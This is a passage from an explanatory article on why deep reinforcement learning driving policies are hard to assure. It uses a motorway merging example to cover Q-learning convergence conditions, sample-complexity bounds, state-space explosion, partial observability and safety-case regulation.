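# Why learned driving policies are hard to assure: convergence limits, state coverage and validation of deep reinforcement learning in autonomous vehicles

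## What is a learned driving policy, and what does it mean to assure one?

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle that chooses what to do next, such as hold the lane, brake, pull out or wait. Engineers can write the rules for these choices by hand, but a learned policy is usually a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters that are set by training on recorded driving or by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, a program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher over time. This method is mathematically guaranteed to find the best possible behaviour under certain conditions, and much of the difficulty in trusting learned policies comes from those conditions.

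Assuring a policy means giving people such as regulators, passengers and other drivers good grounds for believing that it is safe enough to use. Even successful training does not provide those grounds.

### Merging in front of a truck

A car on a motorway on-ramp has to join a lane where a truck is coming up a little way behind, and the ramp is running out. The car can accelerate and merge ahead of the truck, or brake and merge behind it. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated a very similar problem, with a merge zone 70 metres long, in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*. Most of the details here come from their version.

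The state is the description of the situation that the car bases its decision on. For each nearby vehicle, Li and colleagues record whether the car can observe it, how far away it is lengthwise and sideways, and its relative speed in both directions. The actions are the five options the car can choose from: move left, move right, accelerate, decelerate or carry on. The car chooses twice a second, so at 20 metres per second it makes about seven decisions before the merge zone ends.

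After each action comes a reward, a single number that scores the immediate result. Li and colleagues add together a term for safety, a term for completing the merge and a term for keeping up with traffic. The traffic term is 0.1 when the car's speed is close to the average and −0.5 when it is not. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

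Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so braking for the truck can never look worthwhile, because it lowers that reward and its benefit comes only later.

A policy, written π, maps states to actions. It either always gives the same action in the same state or gives each action a probability. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, defines both kinds. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. If the action values are reliable for every state, driving only requires picking the action with the highest value.

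Some invented numbers show how this works. Take γ = 0.9 and the traffic reward above, leave out the bonus for completing the merge, and suppose the car holds traffic speed once it is in the lane. If it accelerates and gets in cleanly ahead of the truck, it collects 0.1 at every decision, which adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. If it brakes, it spends two decisions below traffic speed and then collects the same stream: −0.5 − 0.45 + 0.81 = −0.14. Now let accelerating carry a probability p of an immediate crash, which scores −100 and ends the episode. Then

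Q(s, accelerate) = (1 − p) × 1 − 100p = 1 − 101p

Q(s, decelerate) = −0.14

and accelerating has the higher value whenever p is below about 1.1%.

These sums assume that the present state holds everything relevant to what comes next. This is the Markov property, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, another textbook, writes it as

P(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | S₀, A₀, …, Sₜ, Aₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

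A decision problem is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An MDP is specified by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. A real merge fits this model only loosely, because positions and speeds leave out whether the truck driver has noticed the car, how heavily loaded the trailer is, and whether a motorcycle is hidden behind it. Two moments with identical readings can therefore have quite different futures. Bista calls such problems partially observable, and the usual remedy is to give the policy some memory of earlier observations. Memory helps, but it cannot reveal a motorcycle that the sensors never detected. The convergence proofs apply to the MDP and do not show how closely it matches the road.

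### Copying drivers and learning from consequences

The other main way to train a policy is imitation. Engineers record thousands of merges by human drivers and train the network to reproduce what the drivers did, so every example includes the action the network should learn. In reinforcement learning, the network receives only a score after it acts, and the car's own choices determine which situations it learns from next.

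Imitation quickly brings a policy to ordinary competence, but *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists three weaknesses. Good demonstrations are expensive and often noisy, they rarely include critical events, and the policy's small errors carry the car into positions where no recorded driver ever was, which leads to more errors. For example, a car that has drifted half a metre too close to the truck has no example to copy. *PerlAD* (2026), a training method for driving policies, is motivated by a related problem. Imitation usually trains a policy "open loop", against a fixed recording, while real driving is "closed loop", meaning that each action changes what happens next.

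Reinforcement learning learns from the consequences of its own errors, so it has to make errors during training. Plaat describes a common scheme that takes the best action found so far most of the time and a random one the rest, for example one time in ten. This would be too dangerous on a real ramp beside a truck. Xu and colleagues also report that a policy often needs millions of interactions before it settles. Most of the trial and error therefore happens in simulation.

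Practitioners usually combine the two methods. Xu and colleagues recommend starting with imitation and then refining the policy with reinforcement learning, aimed at long-run objectives such as safety margins and comfort that are hard to express as labelled examples. *CLEAR* (2026) does this in two stages. The first trains a network on expert trajectories to turn camera images and a text instruction into a proposed path. The second runs the network in CARLA, a driving simulator, and applies PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn a correction to the proposed path.

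Industry has moved the same way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, once relied heavily on data from human drivers. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes an inner training loop in which the driving model receives rewards and penalties in a simulator, while a second model, the Critic, grades its behaviour. This requires a closed-loop simulator, in which other vehicles respond to what the car does. If the car brakes for the truck and the simulated truck carries on as it did in the recording, the score measures nothing useful. Waymo (2026) says its system has driven billions of miles in simulation.

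Simulation has drawbacks of its own, so *PerlAD* does without rendered images. It trains on a geometric description of the scene, in which a prediction model moves the other vehicles in response to the car's plan. It beat the previous end-to-end reinforcement learning method by about 10% on the driving score of Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, but that gain was measured in only one simulator. A policy that learns to merge this way also learns from trucks controlled by the prediction model, which may not behave like real ones.

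### Where the policy sits in the car

The traditional design splits driving into a pipeline of stages. Perception finds a truck and estimates its speed, prediction estimates where it will be in three seconds, planning chooses whether to go ahead of it or behind it, and control turns that choice into steering and pedal commands. Engineers can inspect each stage, but errors pass from one to the next. An end-to-end design replaces the pipeline with a single trainable model that maps sensor data to driving actions. Many current systems fall in between, with recognisable stages that are trained together.

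The word "policy" therefore covers more of the driving task in some systems than in others. In an end-to-end system, it covers nearly all of it. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) uses the word only for the tactical level, below the choice of route and above the low-level control of the vehicle. Li and colleagues use it in much the same way. Their policy picks the manoeuvre, a conventional controller works out the steering and acceleration, and a filter between the two replaces any manoeuvre that it predicts will end in a collision.

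Even there, the network usually doesn't control the vehicle directly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo says this layer is also AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, so it is not simply a set of hand-written rules.

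A crash rate for the whole car therefore does not measure the policy alone. It leaves out the policy's mistakes that the filter caught, so the policy can look safer than it is. It can also include crashes caused by perception, because even a policy with perfect judgement will pull out in front of a truck that perception has missed.

### Converged, optimal, safe, and shown to be safe

People often run together four claims about a trained policy. Each can be true while the next is false.

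The weakest claim is that training converged, meaning that more training no longer changes the policy or its values much. In the strict sense, convergence means that the values approach the true optimal ones, which the convergence theorem guarantees if training keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. Engineers often use "converged" to mean only that the score curve has gone flat. That can happen because the car crashed in its first few attempts to go ahead of the truck and has braked ever since.

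A policy is optimal for a particular reward in a particular MDP when no other policy has a higher expected return. In the worked example, the optimal policy pulls out in front of the truck whenever the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 89. Raising the crash penalty tenfold, to −1,000, lowers that threshold to about 1 in 880, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Li and colleagues point out that a policy that maximises a weighted sum of rewards need not maximise the safety term. They keep that term in the reward but also require the expected total of a separate safety cost to stay under a limit, which varies between 0 and 0.1 according to traffic and how much risk the user will accept. This makes the trade-off more explicit than a weight does, but someone still has to choose the limit.

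A car is safe if the risk of harm in actual use stays below an accepted level, which cannot be zero. Makantasis and colleagues state that no learned policy can guarantee absolute safety, and they add hand-written rules with the narrower aim of ensuring that the car is never responsible for a crash. Li and colleagues' results from the merging simulator show that a near-optimal policy can still be far from safe. Cars trained with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms collided in between 3 and 18 of every 1,000 merges, depending on the algorithm and the density of traffic. Li and colleagues' own version, with the constraint and the filter, reduced this to between 3 and 5. They also prove that its training converges to a near-optimal solution, under an assumption about how imperfect each training update can be. At 3 collisions per 1,000 merges, a commuter who merges twice each working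 day would expect more than one collision a year.

Safety does not imply optimality either. A car that waits at the end of the ramp for an enormous gap may be very safe but far from optimal.

The last claim is that there is good evidence that the policy is safe. A policy may be safe without anyone being able to know it, and an unsafe one can appear safe for a long time. If the true risk is 1 crash in 1,000 merges, the policy still has a better than one-in-three chance of completing 1,000 test merges without a crash.

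### Assurance and its vocabulary

Assurance is the work of justifying that last claim. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint ISO/IEC/IEEE standard on assurance vocabulary, describes assurance in terms of claims about a system and the argument and evidence that support them. For example, the claim might be that a car merges safely, and the evidence might be ten thousand simulated merges. The argument would then be the reasoning for why simulated merges count as evidence about real ones, and it is usually the hardest of the three to supply.

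Much of the evidence comes from verification and validation, two terms that are easily confused. Verification checks whether the system meets its written specification, for example whether the car always leaves the required two-second gap to the truck ahead. Validation checks whether a system that meets its specification does what people need in real use, including whether two seconds is enough behind a loaded truck on a wet road. Both are harder for learned policies, because a network trained on a reward has no line of code for the two-second rule that an inspector could read, and nobody can list in advance every situation the car ought to handle.

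Every such claim must also be limited to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. A policy might be fit only for dry motorway ramps in daylight. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT, the UN's global technical regulation on automated driving sets its safety benchmark inside the ODD and leaves the engineering method to the manufacturer.

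Regulators are now asking explicitly for the fourth claim. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road trials to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The rule is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries six months to object, and the regulation will stand unless more than a fifth of them do. Waymo applies a similar test to itself, releasing an updated driver only after its safety process has confirmed the "absence of unreasonable risk".

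A convergence proof gives a mathematical guarantee about the procedure that produced a driving policy, but only if training tries every action in every state infinitely often. Training for driving cannot meet that condition, so trust in the learned policy must come from somewhere else.

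## What does the convergence theorem for reinforcement learning promise?

The standard proof that reinforcement learning finds the best behaviour covers only Q-learning, an algorithm Christopher Watkins devised in 1989. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that the algorithm's estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if training meets certain conditions. The theorem applies to a program that stores its values in a table and has unlimited time. Later work quantified how much time the program needs and found ways to avoid the strictest condition by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee.

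### The update rule and the theorem

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of a state and an action. The entry is the current estimate of that action's value under the best possible policy. Each time the program takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action b with the highest estimated value in the next state. The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the target, from not at all at α = 0 to all the way at α = 1. Every other entry in the table keeps its old value.

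The target includes the table's own estimates (bootstrapping), so early targets can be badly wrong. It also uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the program takes that action. Q-learning can therefore learn the values of the best policy from data gathered by a different policy, even one that picks actions at random. This is called off-policy learning.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

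- The world is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.
- The program keeps a separate table entry for every state-action pair.
- No reward exceeds some fixed size.
- The discount factor γ is below 1. (Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to γ = 1 for tasks that are certain to end.)
- The step sizes α₁, α₂, … on successive visits to each pair lie between 0 and 1, and satisfy Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞.
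- Training tries every action in every state infinitely often.

If the theorem's conditions hold, Q(s, a) converges with probability 1 to the optimal value Q*(s, a) for every state-action pair, and a program that picks the action with the highest value in each state will act optimally.

Each of the two conditions on the sums rules out a particular failure. If the step on the i-th visit is 1/(i + 1), both conditions hold, because the steps ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … add up to infinity and their squares add up to about 0.64. The entry is then the average of its initial value and all the targets so far. A constant step of 0.1 breaks the second condition, and the entry keeps fluctuating with every chance outcome. Steps of 1/(i + 1)² break the first because they shrink too fast. They multiply the initial error by (1 − ¼)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals exactly ½, so half of that error stays in the entry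 however many visits follow.

Watkins and Dayan call infinite visitation the most important condition. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out that the condition on the first sum already implies it. No step is larger than 1, so the steps for a state-action pair can only add up to infinity if the pair is visited infinitely often. Training may jump from any state to any other between trials instead of following one continuous journey, which matters later for simulators.

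The visits must be new experiences, however. Many programs store their experiences and reuse them, and could do so forever with a finite record. Watkins and Dayan note that, in the limit, this finds the best actions for the observed sample, which may not be the best actions for the real environment. For example, replaying one lucky merge in front of a truck a thousand times adds no information about trucks.

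### Why the values converge

The proof starts from an equation that the optimal values satisfy. Write R(s, a) for the average reward and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of arriving in s′. Then

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q*(s′, b)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the Bellman optimality equation. A program that knew R and P could start with any table, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as its new table, and repeat. Each round reduces the largest error in the table by at least the factor γ:

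max |Q_new − Q*| ≤ γ max |Q_old − Q*|

Subtracting the equation for Q* from the one for the new table shows why, because the rewards cancel. For any state, the highest entries in the old table and in Q* differ by at most the old table's largest error. Averaging over next states cannot increase that difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. With γ = 0.9, if the largest error starts at 100, it is at most 90 after one round, at most 81 after two, and less than 1 after 44.

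Q-learning does not know R or P. It sees one reward and one next state at a time, so its target equals the right-hand side of the equation only on average, with random noise on top. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, handled the noise with stochastic approximation, a branch of statistics that studies how to solve an equation from noisy measurements. They write Δ for the error Q − Q* and turn the update into

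Δ ← (1 − α) Δ + α F

where F is the error of the target. On average F is no larger than γ times the worst error in the table, and its variance stays under control as long as the variance of the rewards does. The contraction then pulls the errors towards zero, while the two conditions on the step sizes make the noise average out.

The textbook results of the time did not cover this case. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, explains that the usual proofs use a smooth measure of total error, such as Euclidean distance, but for discounted problems the Bellman operation is a contraction only when error is measured by the largest single error. His proof works in stages. Suppose every error stays below D from some moment on. Once the noise has died down, each update pulls its entry towards a target whose error is at most about γD. After enough of these updates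 to every entry, all the errors stay below a new limit, slightly above γD but still below D, and the next stage begins.

The least-visited entry therefore determines how long each stage takes. If training stops visiting a state-action pair, the error in its entry stops shrinking and can spread to the entries for states that lead to it.

Tsitsiklis also relaxed some of the original conditions. Individual rewards may be arbitrarily large if their variance is finite, and the choice of what to try next may depend on everything that has happened so far. He still required every entry to be updated infinitely often.

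### An action that training never tries

The merging example from the previous section shows what happens without endless visits. Braking was worth −0.14 there. If accelerating in front of the truck causes a crash with probability 0.5%, it is worth 0.495 and is the optimal action. We assume the table already holds correct values for all later states, so the target for braking is always −0.14.

Now let the table start with 0 for braking and a cautious −5 for accelerating, set α to 0.5, and let the program always take the action with the higher entry. (A constant step does no harm here, since braking always has the same outcome.)

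| Merges so far | Q(s, brake) | Q(s, accelerate) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | brake |
| 1 | −0.07 | −5 | brake |
| 2 | −0.105 | −5 | brake |
| 10 | −0.1399 | −5 | brake |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | −5 | brake |
| True optimal values | −0.14 | 0.495 | accelerate |

After ten merges, the entry for braking is almost exact. The entry for accelerating stays at −5, which is wrong by about 5.5, because the program updates only the pair it has just tried and never tries accelerating again.

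Starting with a high value instead helps only for a while. If the entry for accelerating begins at 5, the program tries it, merges cleanly, and lowers the entry to 3, then 2, then 1.5. But on average one merge in 200 ends in a crash with a reward of −100. The first crash lowers the entry from about 1 to about −49.5, and the program brakes from then on. To correct an entry lowered by a rare crash, it has to occasionally retry actions that look bad.

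### Learning from one's own behaviour

Q-learning leaves open how the program picks its actions during training, so long as it keeps trying everything. Other algorithms learn the value of the policy they are actually following, exploration included. One of these on-policy methods, SARSA, uses nearly the same update, but its target contains the value of the action a′ that the program really takes next:

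Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

If the program sometimes explores by acting recklessly in s′, the resulting penalties lower the value of going to s′. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state example with γ = 0.9 in which this changes the best choice. Without exploration, one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If the program explores half the time, the first falls to 58.6 and the second to 58.8, because the second avoids a state with a heavily penalised option. Values that account for exploration may be more suitable for a robot that learns in a dangerous place, because the robot has to survive its own exploration.

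For SARSA to reach the optimal policy, exploration must therefore decrease toward zero but never stop. Singh and colleagues require the program to take each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and in the limit to always choose the action with the highest value. They call this "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. They prove that both the values and the policy converge to the optimum if the program meets these conditions, stores its values in a lookup table, and satisfies the usual requirements on step sizes and rewards.

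One schedule that qualifies is to explore with probability c/n on the n-th visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. The probability falls to zero, but the sum of c/n over all visits is infinite, so exploration never ends, though it becomes extremely rare. With c = 0.5, the expected number of exploratory choices in a state is about 3.7 after 1,000 visits and 7.2 after a million. If the program spreads these choices evenly over five actions, the number available to the car in Li and colleagues' merging simulation, then a million visits to the same traffic situation will include, on average, about 1.4 exploratory tries of each action.

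Singh and colleagues also assume that the program can reach every state from every other state. A crash that wrecks the car breaks this assumption unless somebody resets the environment. If exploration continues at a constant rate instead of fading, the program can still adapt to changes, but its actions never become fully optimal.

Programs can succeed without meeting these conditions. Singh and colleagues list several that did so while always taking the action that looked best, including the world's best backgammon program of the time and systems for scheduling space shuttle work and controlling lifts. The conditions are therefore sufficient for success but not necessary. A designer whose system doesn't meet them, though, has no theorem to rely on and must test whether it works.

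### How much data a finite guarantee needs

The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit, so a table can be approaching the optimal values and still be useless after a century of training. Finite-data versions of the theorem bound the number of samples needed to bring every entry within an acceptable error ε of its optimal value, with high probability. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the sharpest known results.

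Their result for ordinary Q-learning concerns one long run in which a fixed policy drives and the algorithm learns from the resulting data, updating one entry per decision. The minimum occupancy, μ_min, is the long-run share of decisions that fall on the least visited state-action pair. The mixing time, t_mix, measures how long the starting point affects which pairs are visited. It is the number of steps after which the distribution over pairs is within ¼ of its long-run distribution, in total variation distance, whatever the starting point. The theorem assumes that the starting point's influence shrinks at a steady geometric rate, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that γ is at least ½ and that ε is at most 1.

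Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of decisions that suffices is

1 / (μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) + t_mix / (μ_min (1 − γ))

The ε² term comes from averaging out noise, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The 1/μ_min term is the average time between visits to the rarest pair. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count towards a value, and it is raised to the fourth power because errors in later states feed back into earlier ones.

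Part of that fourth power comes from a weakness of Q-learning itself, because the maximum in the target tends to pick out whichever estimate is too high by chance. If five actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate averages about 1.16. Chen and colleagues report a matching lower bound for the first term, so a better analysis of the same algorithm will not remove the fourth power.

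The second term covers the warm-up period before the long run starts to behave like a series of independent trials, and it hardly depends on ε. A similar analysis works without assuming mixing. It uses the cover time instead, a length such that any stretch of the run at least that long has at least an even chance of including every state-action pair.

Some round numbers show the scale. Take γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 10⁻⁶. At ten decisions a second, γ = 0.99 corresponds to looking about ten seconds ahead. Values can reach 100, so an error of 0.1 is one part in a thousand. The first term is then

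10⁶ × 10⁸ × 10² = 10¹⁶ decisions

which takes about 32 million years at ten per second. The second term is t_mix × 10⁸, so even a mixing time of 10,000 steps adds only 10¹² decisions.

This calculation shows how the requirement scales and is not a forecast of training time for a car. It leaves out constants and logarithms that would raise the figure, and it covers the worst case, though many real problems are easier. It also assumes one car, a fixed behaviour policy and values stored in a table. Actual driving policies use neural networks, for which the theorem does not hold as it stands.

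The scaling is still informative. Accepting an error of 1 instead of 0.1 cuts the time to about 320,000 years. Lowering γ to 0.9 cuts it to about 3,200 years, but also shortens the planning horizon to one second, which is too short for most merges. If the rarest state-action pair comes up once in a billion decisions instead of once in a million, the time rises to 32 billion years. If the behaviour policy never takes some action in some state, μ_min is zero and no amount of data is enough.

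### Does optimality require endless visits?

Reinforcement learning must visit every state-action pair infinitely often to guarantee exact values in every state of an environment with randomness, but not to guarantee behaviour that is very probably close to optimal. People often shorten the theorem to the broader claim that reinforcement learning is guaranteed to be optimal only if it visits every pair infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan themselves come close to this, writing that "no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under weaker conditions".

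Chen and colleagues' lower-bound argument shows why learning exact values takes unlimited data. They construct two small worlds in which a program earns a reward of 1 at every step until it falls into a permanent state with no reward. The worlds differ only in the chance of falling. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a permitted error ε of 0.1, their formulas give a chance of 0.337% per step in one world and 0.333% in the other, which makes the starting state worth 75.0 and 75.2. With 300,000 samples or fewer, any estimation method has more than a 10% chance of missing the true value by over 0.1 in at least one of the worlds. This threshold grows as 1/ε², so it increases without limit as ε approaches zero.

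A program can act well without knowing the exact values. In the merging example, the values of the two actions differ by 0.635, so estimates that are each within 0.3 of the truth put them in the right order. A finite number of trials can produce such estimates with high probability, but never with certainty, because a run of bad luck is always possible. Two lines of research provide guarantees of this kind, one by choosing better what to try and the other by changing how the program obtains its data.

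**Optimistic exploration.** The first approach treats ignorance as a reason to try something. Its simplest form is for a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. For each machine, the gambler adds a bonus to the average payout so far and plays the machine with the highest total:

average payout + √( 2 log(T²/δ) / N )

Here N is the number of times the gambler has played that machine, T is the total number of rounds and δ is the accepted chance of error. With T = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the bonus is about 6.4 after one play and 0.64 after a hundred. The gambler therefore tries a machine again after one bad result, whereas the greedy car never tried accelerating again after its first crash. After many bad results, the bonus is too small to make up for them, and the gambler stops playing that machine. The gambler mostly plays machines that might still be the best.

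The full version for decision processes works in episodes of H steps each. The best current algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation, estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, adds a bonus to every pair and follows the policy that looks best on these generous estimates. It revises the estimates only when the count for some pair reaches a power of two. With S states, A actions and K episodes, the total reward that it loses compared with a perfect player is of the order of √(SAH³K), again without logarithms. Dividing by K gives an average loss of √(SAH³/K) per episode, and setting this equal to ε gives

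K = SAH³ / ε² episodes, or SAH⁴ / ε² decisions

A policy picked at random from those the algorithm used during learning will then, with high probability, be within ε of optimal. Chen and colleagues show that no algorithm can do fundamentally better on this kind of task. They add that the corresponding question is not fully solved for endless discounted tasks, the kind the original theorem covers.

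This bound does not include μ_min because the guarantee covers only the expected return from the usual starting situations and does not require a correct value in every state. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and H is 100, a state that occurs in one episode in a million can change the expected return by at most 0.0001, however badly the policy behaves there. The algorithm can therefore neglect that state and still meet its target. That is reasonable for a game, but for a driving policy the neglected state could be the one with a motorcycle behind the truck. The bonus also steers the program towards the actions it has tried least, which on a real ramp would include pulling out in front of trucks.

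The second approach removes the exploration problem by assuming a simulator that can start in any state. The program can choose any state and action, any number of times, and each time the simulator returns a randomly drawn next state. Researchers call this a generative model. The program can go directly to a rare situation instead of driving for a million decisions to get back to it, so it can try every state-action pair the same number of times.

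The most efficient known method here is also a very simple one. It samples every pair equally often, uses the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities, and computes the best policy for the estimated world. Chen and colleagues prove that this gives a policy within ε of optimal from every state after about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) samples

and that no method can manage with substantially fewer in the worst case. Plain Q-learning with the same simulator needs (1 − γ)⁴ in place of (1 − γ)³, again because of its overestimates. The method still visits every pair, but finitely often, and it works even when the samples are too few for an accurate model of the world. The policy only needs the errors to stay small in their effect on the values.

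The table compares the bounds for a world with one million state-action pairs, with γ = 0.99 or H = 100 and ε = 0.1. The entry for the single long run omits the mixing term and is for the best case, in which the behaviour policy visits all pairs equally often.

| Setting | What the guarantee covers | Samples, in order of magnitude | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long run, fixed behaviour, Q-learning | Every action value | 1 / (μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) | 10¹⁶ |
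| Optimistic exploration in episodes | Expected return from the usual starts | SAH⁴ / ε² | 10¹⁶ |
| Resettable simulator, Q-learning | Every action value | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) | 10¹⁶ |
| Resettable simulator, estimated model | The policy's return from every state | SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) | 10¹⁴ |

If the rarest state-action pair came up once in 10¹² decisions instead of once in a million, the figure for the long run would rise to 10²² and the other three would not change. So the cleverer methods protect against uneven visiting, but each of their bounds still grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs.

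A simulator is also faster, because its samples are independent and many machines can draw them at once. At a billion samples a second, 10¹⁴ samples take about 28 hours. But the guarantee then applies to the simulated road, and where simulated trucks behave differently from real ones, more samples will only make the program converge more closely on the wrong answer.

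## Why can a car not visit every state often enough?

The designers of a driving policy can meet some of the theorem's conditions because they set the bounds on the reward, the discount factor and the schedule of step sizes. The other conditions concern the driving environment, which must have finitely many states, the Markov property and fixed transition probabilities, and the car must visit every state-action pair infinitely often. None of these conditions holds for a car in traffic, and several of the remedies for one failure make another worse.

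### Counting the states

Suppose a car records four numbers for each of the six nearest vehicles, the two distances and two relative speeds used in Li and colleagues' merging policy. If a table divides each number into ten levels, the six vehicles together have (10⁴)⁶ = 10²⁴ possible states.

A million cars, each making ten decisions a second, together make 10⁷ decisions a second. Even if the fleet never repeated a state, it would need 10¹⁷ seconds, or about three billion years, to visit each state once. Trying five actions in every state would take about 16 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. Real traffic also repeats itself. If every visit landed on a random state, seeing every state at least once would take about 55 times as long as it would without repeats, because most later visits would land on states the fleet had already seen.

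Some of these states are impossible, because two cars cannot occupy the same place, and others are duplicates, because swapping two identical vehicles changes nothing. Removing the duplicates alone reduces the count by a factor of 720, which brings the time to visit each state once down to about 4.4 million years. But ten levels per number are very coarse. Over a range of 100 metres, each level covers ten metres, so a safe gap and no gap can fall in the same level. With 100 levels per number, there are 10⁴⁸ states, even before including the shape of the road, the weather, signals and pedestrians.

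One visit to each state is also far too few. If pulling out in front of the truck causes a crash one time in 200, a single try will almost certainly make it look harmless.

### States that never recur

Distances and speeds vary continuously. If a truck is 31.274 metres behind and closing at 2.618 metres per second, the car will practically never encounter exactly that combination again, so almost every entry in a table of exact states would be visited at most once. Any guarantee for continuous states therefore has to assume that nearby states behave alike. The usual assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the state changes the reward and the probabilities of what follows by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

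Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, prove that a version of Q-learning converges under this assumption. Their algorithm covers the state space with small overlapping balls and estimates the value at the centre of each ball from all the observations that fall inside it. It waits until the data include every action in every ball, updates all the values together and starts again. They also prove a limit that applies to any algorithm. In a state space with d dimensions, the data needed in the worst case to bring every value within ε of the truth grow at least as fast as

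(1/ε)^(d+2)

With 24 dimensions, halving the error takes about 67 million (2²⁶) times as much data, compared with four times as much for a finite table. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2023) presents an algorithm that attains this rate, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate without assuming more about the problem.

Real driving is probably much easier than the worst case, since a car six lanes away rarely affects the right decision. But the assumption that nearby states behave alike is weakest close to a crash, where a centimetre can separate an ordinary reward from −100. Suppose slight uncertainty about position spreads that drop over ten centimetres, so that the expected reward falls by 1,000 per metre. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, Shah and Xie's proof then uses balls with a radius of at most 2.5 micrometres. Larger balls might work in practice, but the proof wouldn't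 apply to them.

### What the sensors miss

A van parked beside a crossing can hide a pedestrian. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), which models this situation, lists three unknowns: whether a pedestrian is there, their position and speed, and how they will behave, including how close the car will be when they start to cross. The Markov property therefore fails, as it did with the motorcycle hidden behind the truck.

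Memory is the usual remedy for hidden pedestrians, but it helps only if the car's sensors detected them earlier. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) simulates one crossing where a pedestrian is briefly visible before disappearing behind a vehicle, and another where the vehicle hides the pedestrian until they step out. Memory also multiplies the number of states. A policy that uses the last three snapshots of six vehicles has 10⁷² possible inputs, compared with 10²⁴ for one snapshot.

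Q-learning can still converge when part of the situation is hidden, but the values it reaches have a different meaning. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove convergence if long-run frequencies settle down during training and every observed state-action pair keeps recurring. The table then holds the optimal values of an averaged decision process, in which the probability of moving from s to s′ is

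P*(s′ | s, a) = Σ w(h | s, a) P(s′ | s, h, a)

The sum runs over h, the hidden part of the situation, such as whether a pedestrian is behind the van. The weight w(h | s, a) is the share of training visits to the pair (s, a) in which h was the case, and rewards are averaged over h in the same way. These weights depend on how the car drove during training. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) likewise finds that the learned values and the resulting policy depend on the policy that gathered the data. The car must still visit every pair infinitely often, as *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) assumes.

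An example with invented numbers shows how dangerous this dependence can be. Suppose a pedestrian is behind the van on 1% of passes, and keeping speed then causes a crash half the time. The table records only the van, the car's speed and that nobody is in view. If the training policy chooses its speed at random, keeping speed leads to a crash once in 200 passes. Now suppose the data come from human drivers who often saw the pedestrian walk behind the van, so they slow down in 95% of the cases where somebody is there and keep their speed otherwise. Only about one in 4,000 of their full-speed passes ends in a crash.

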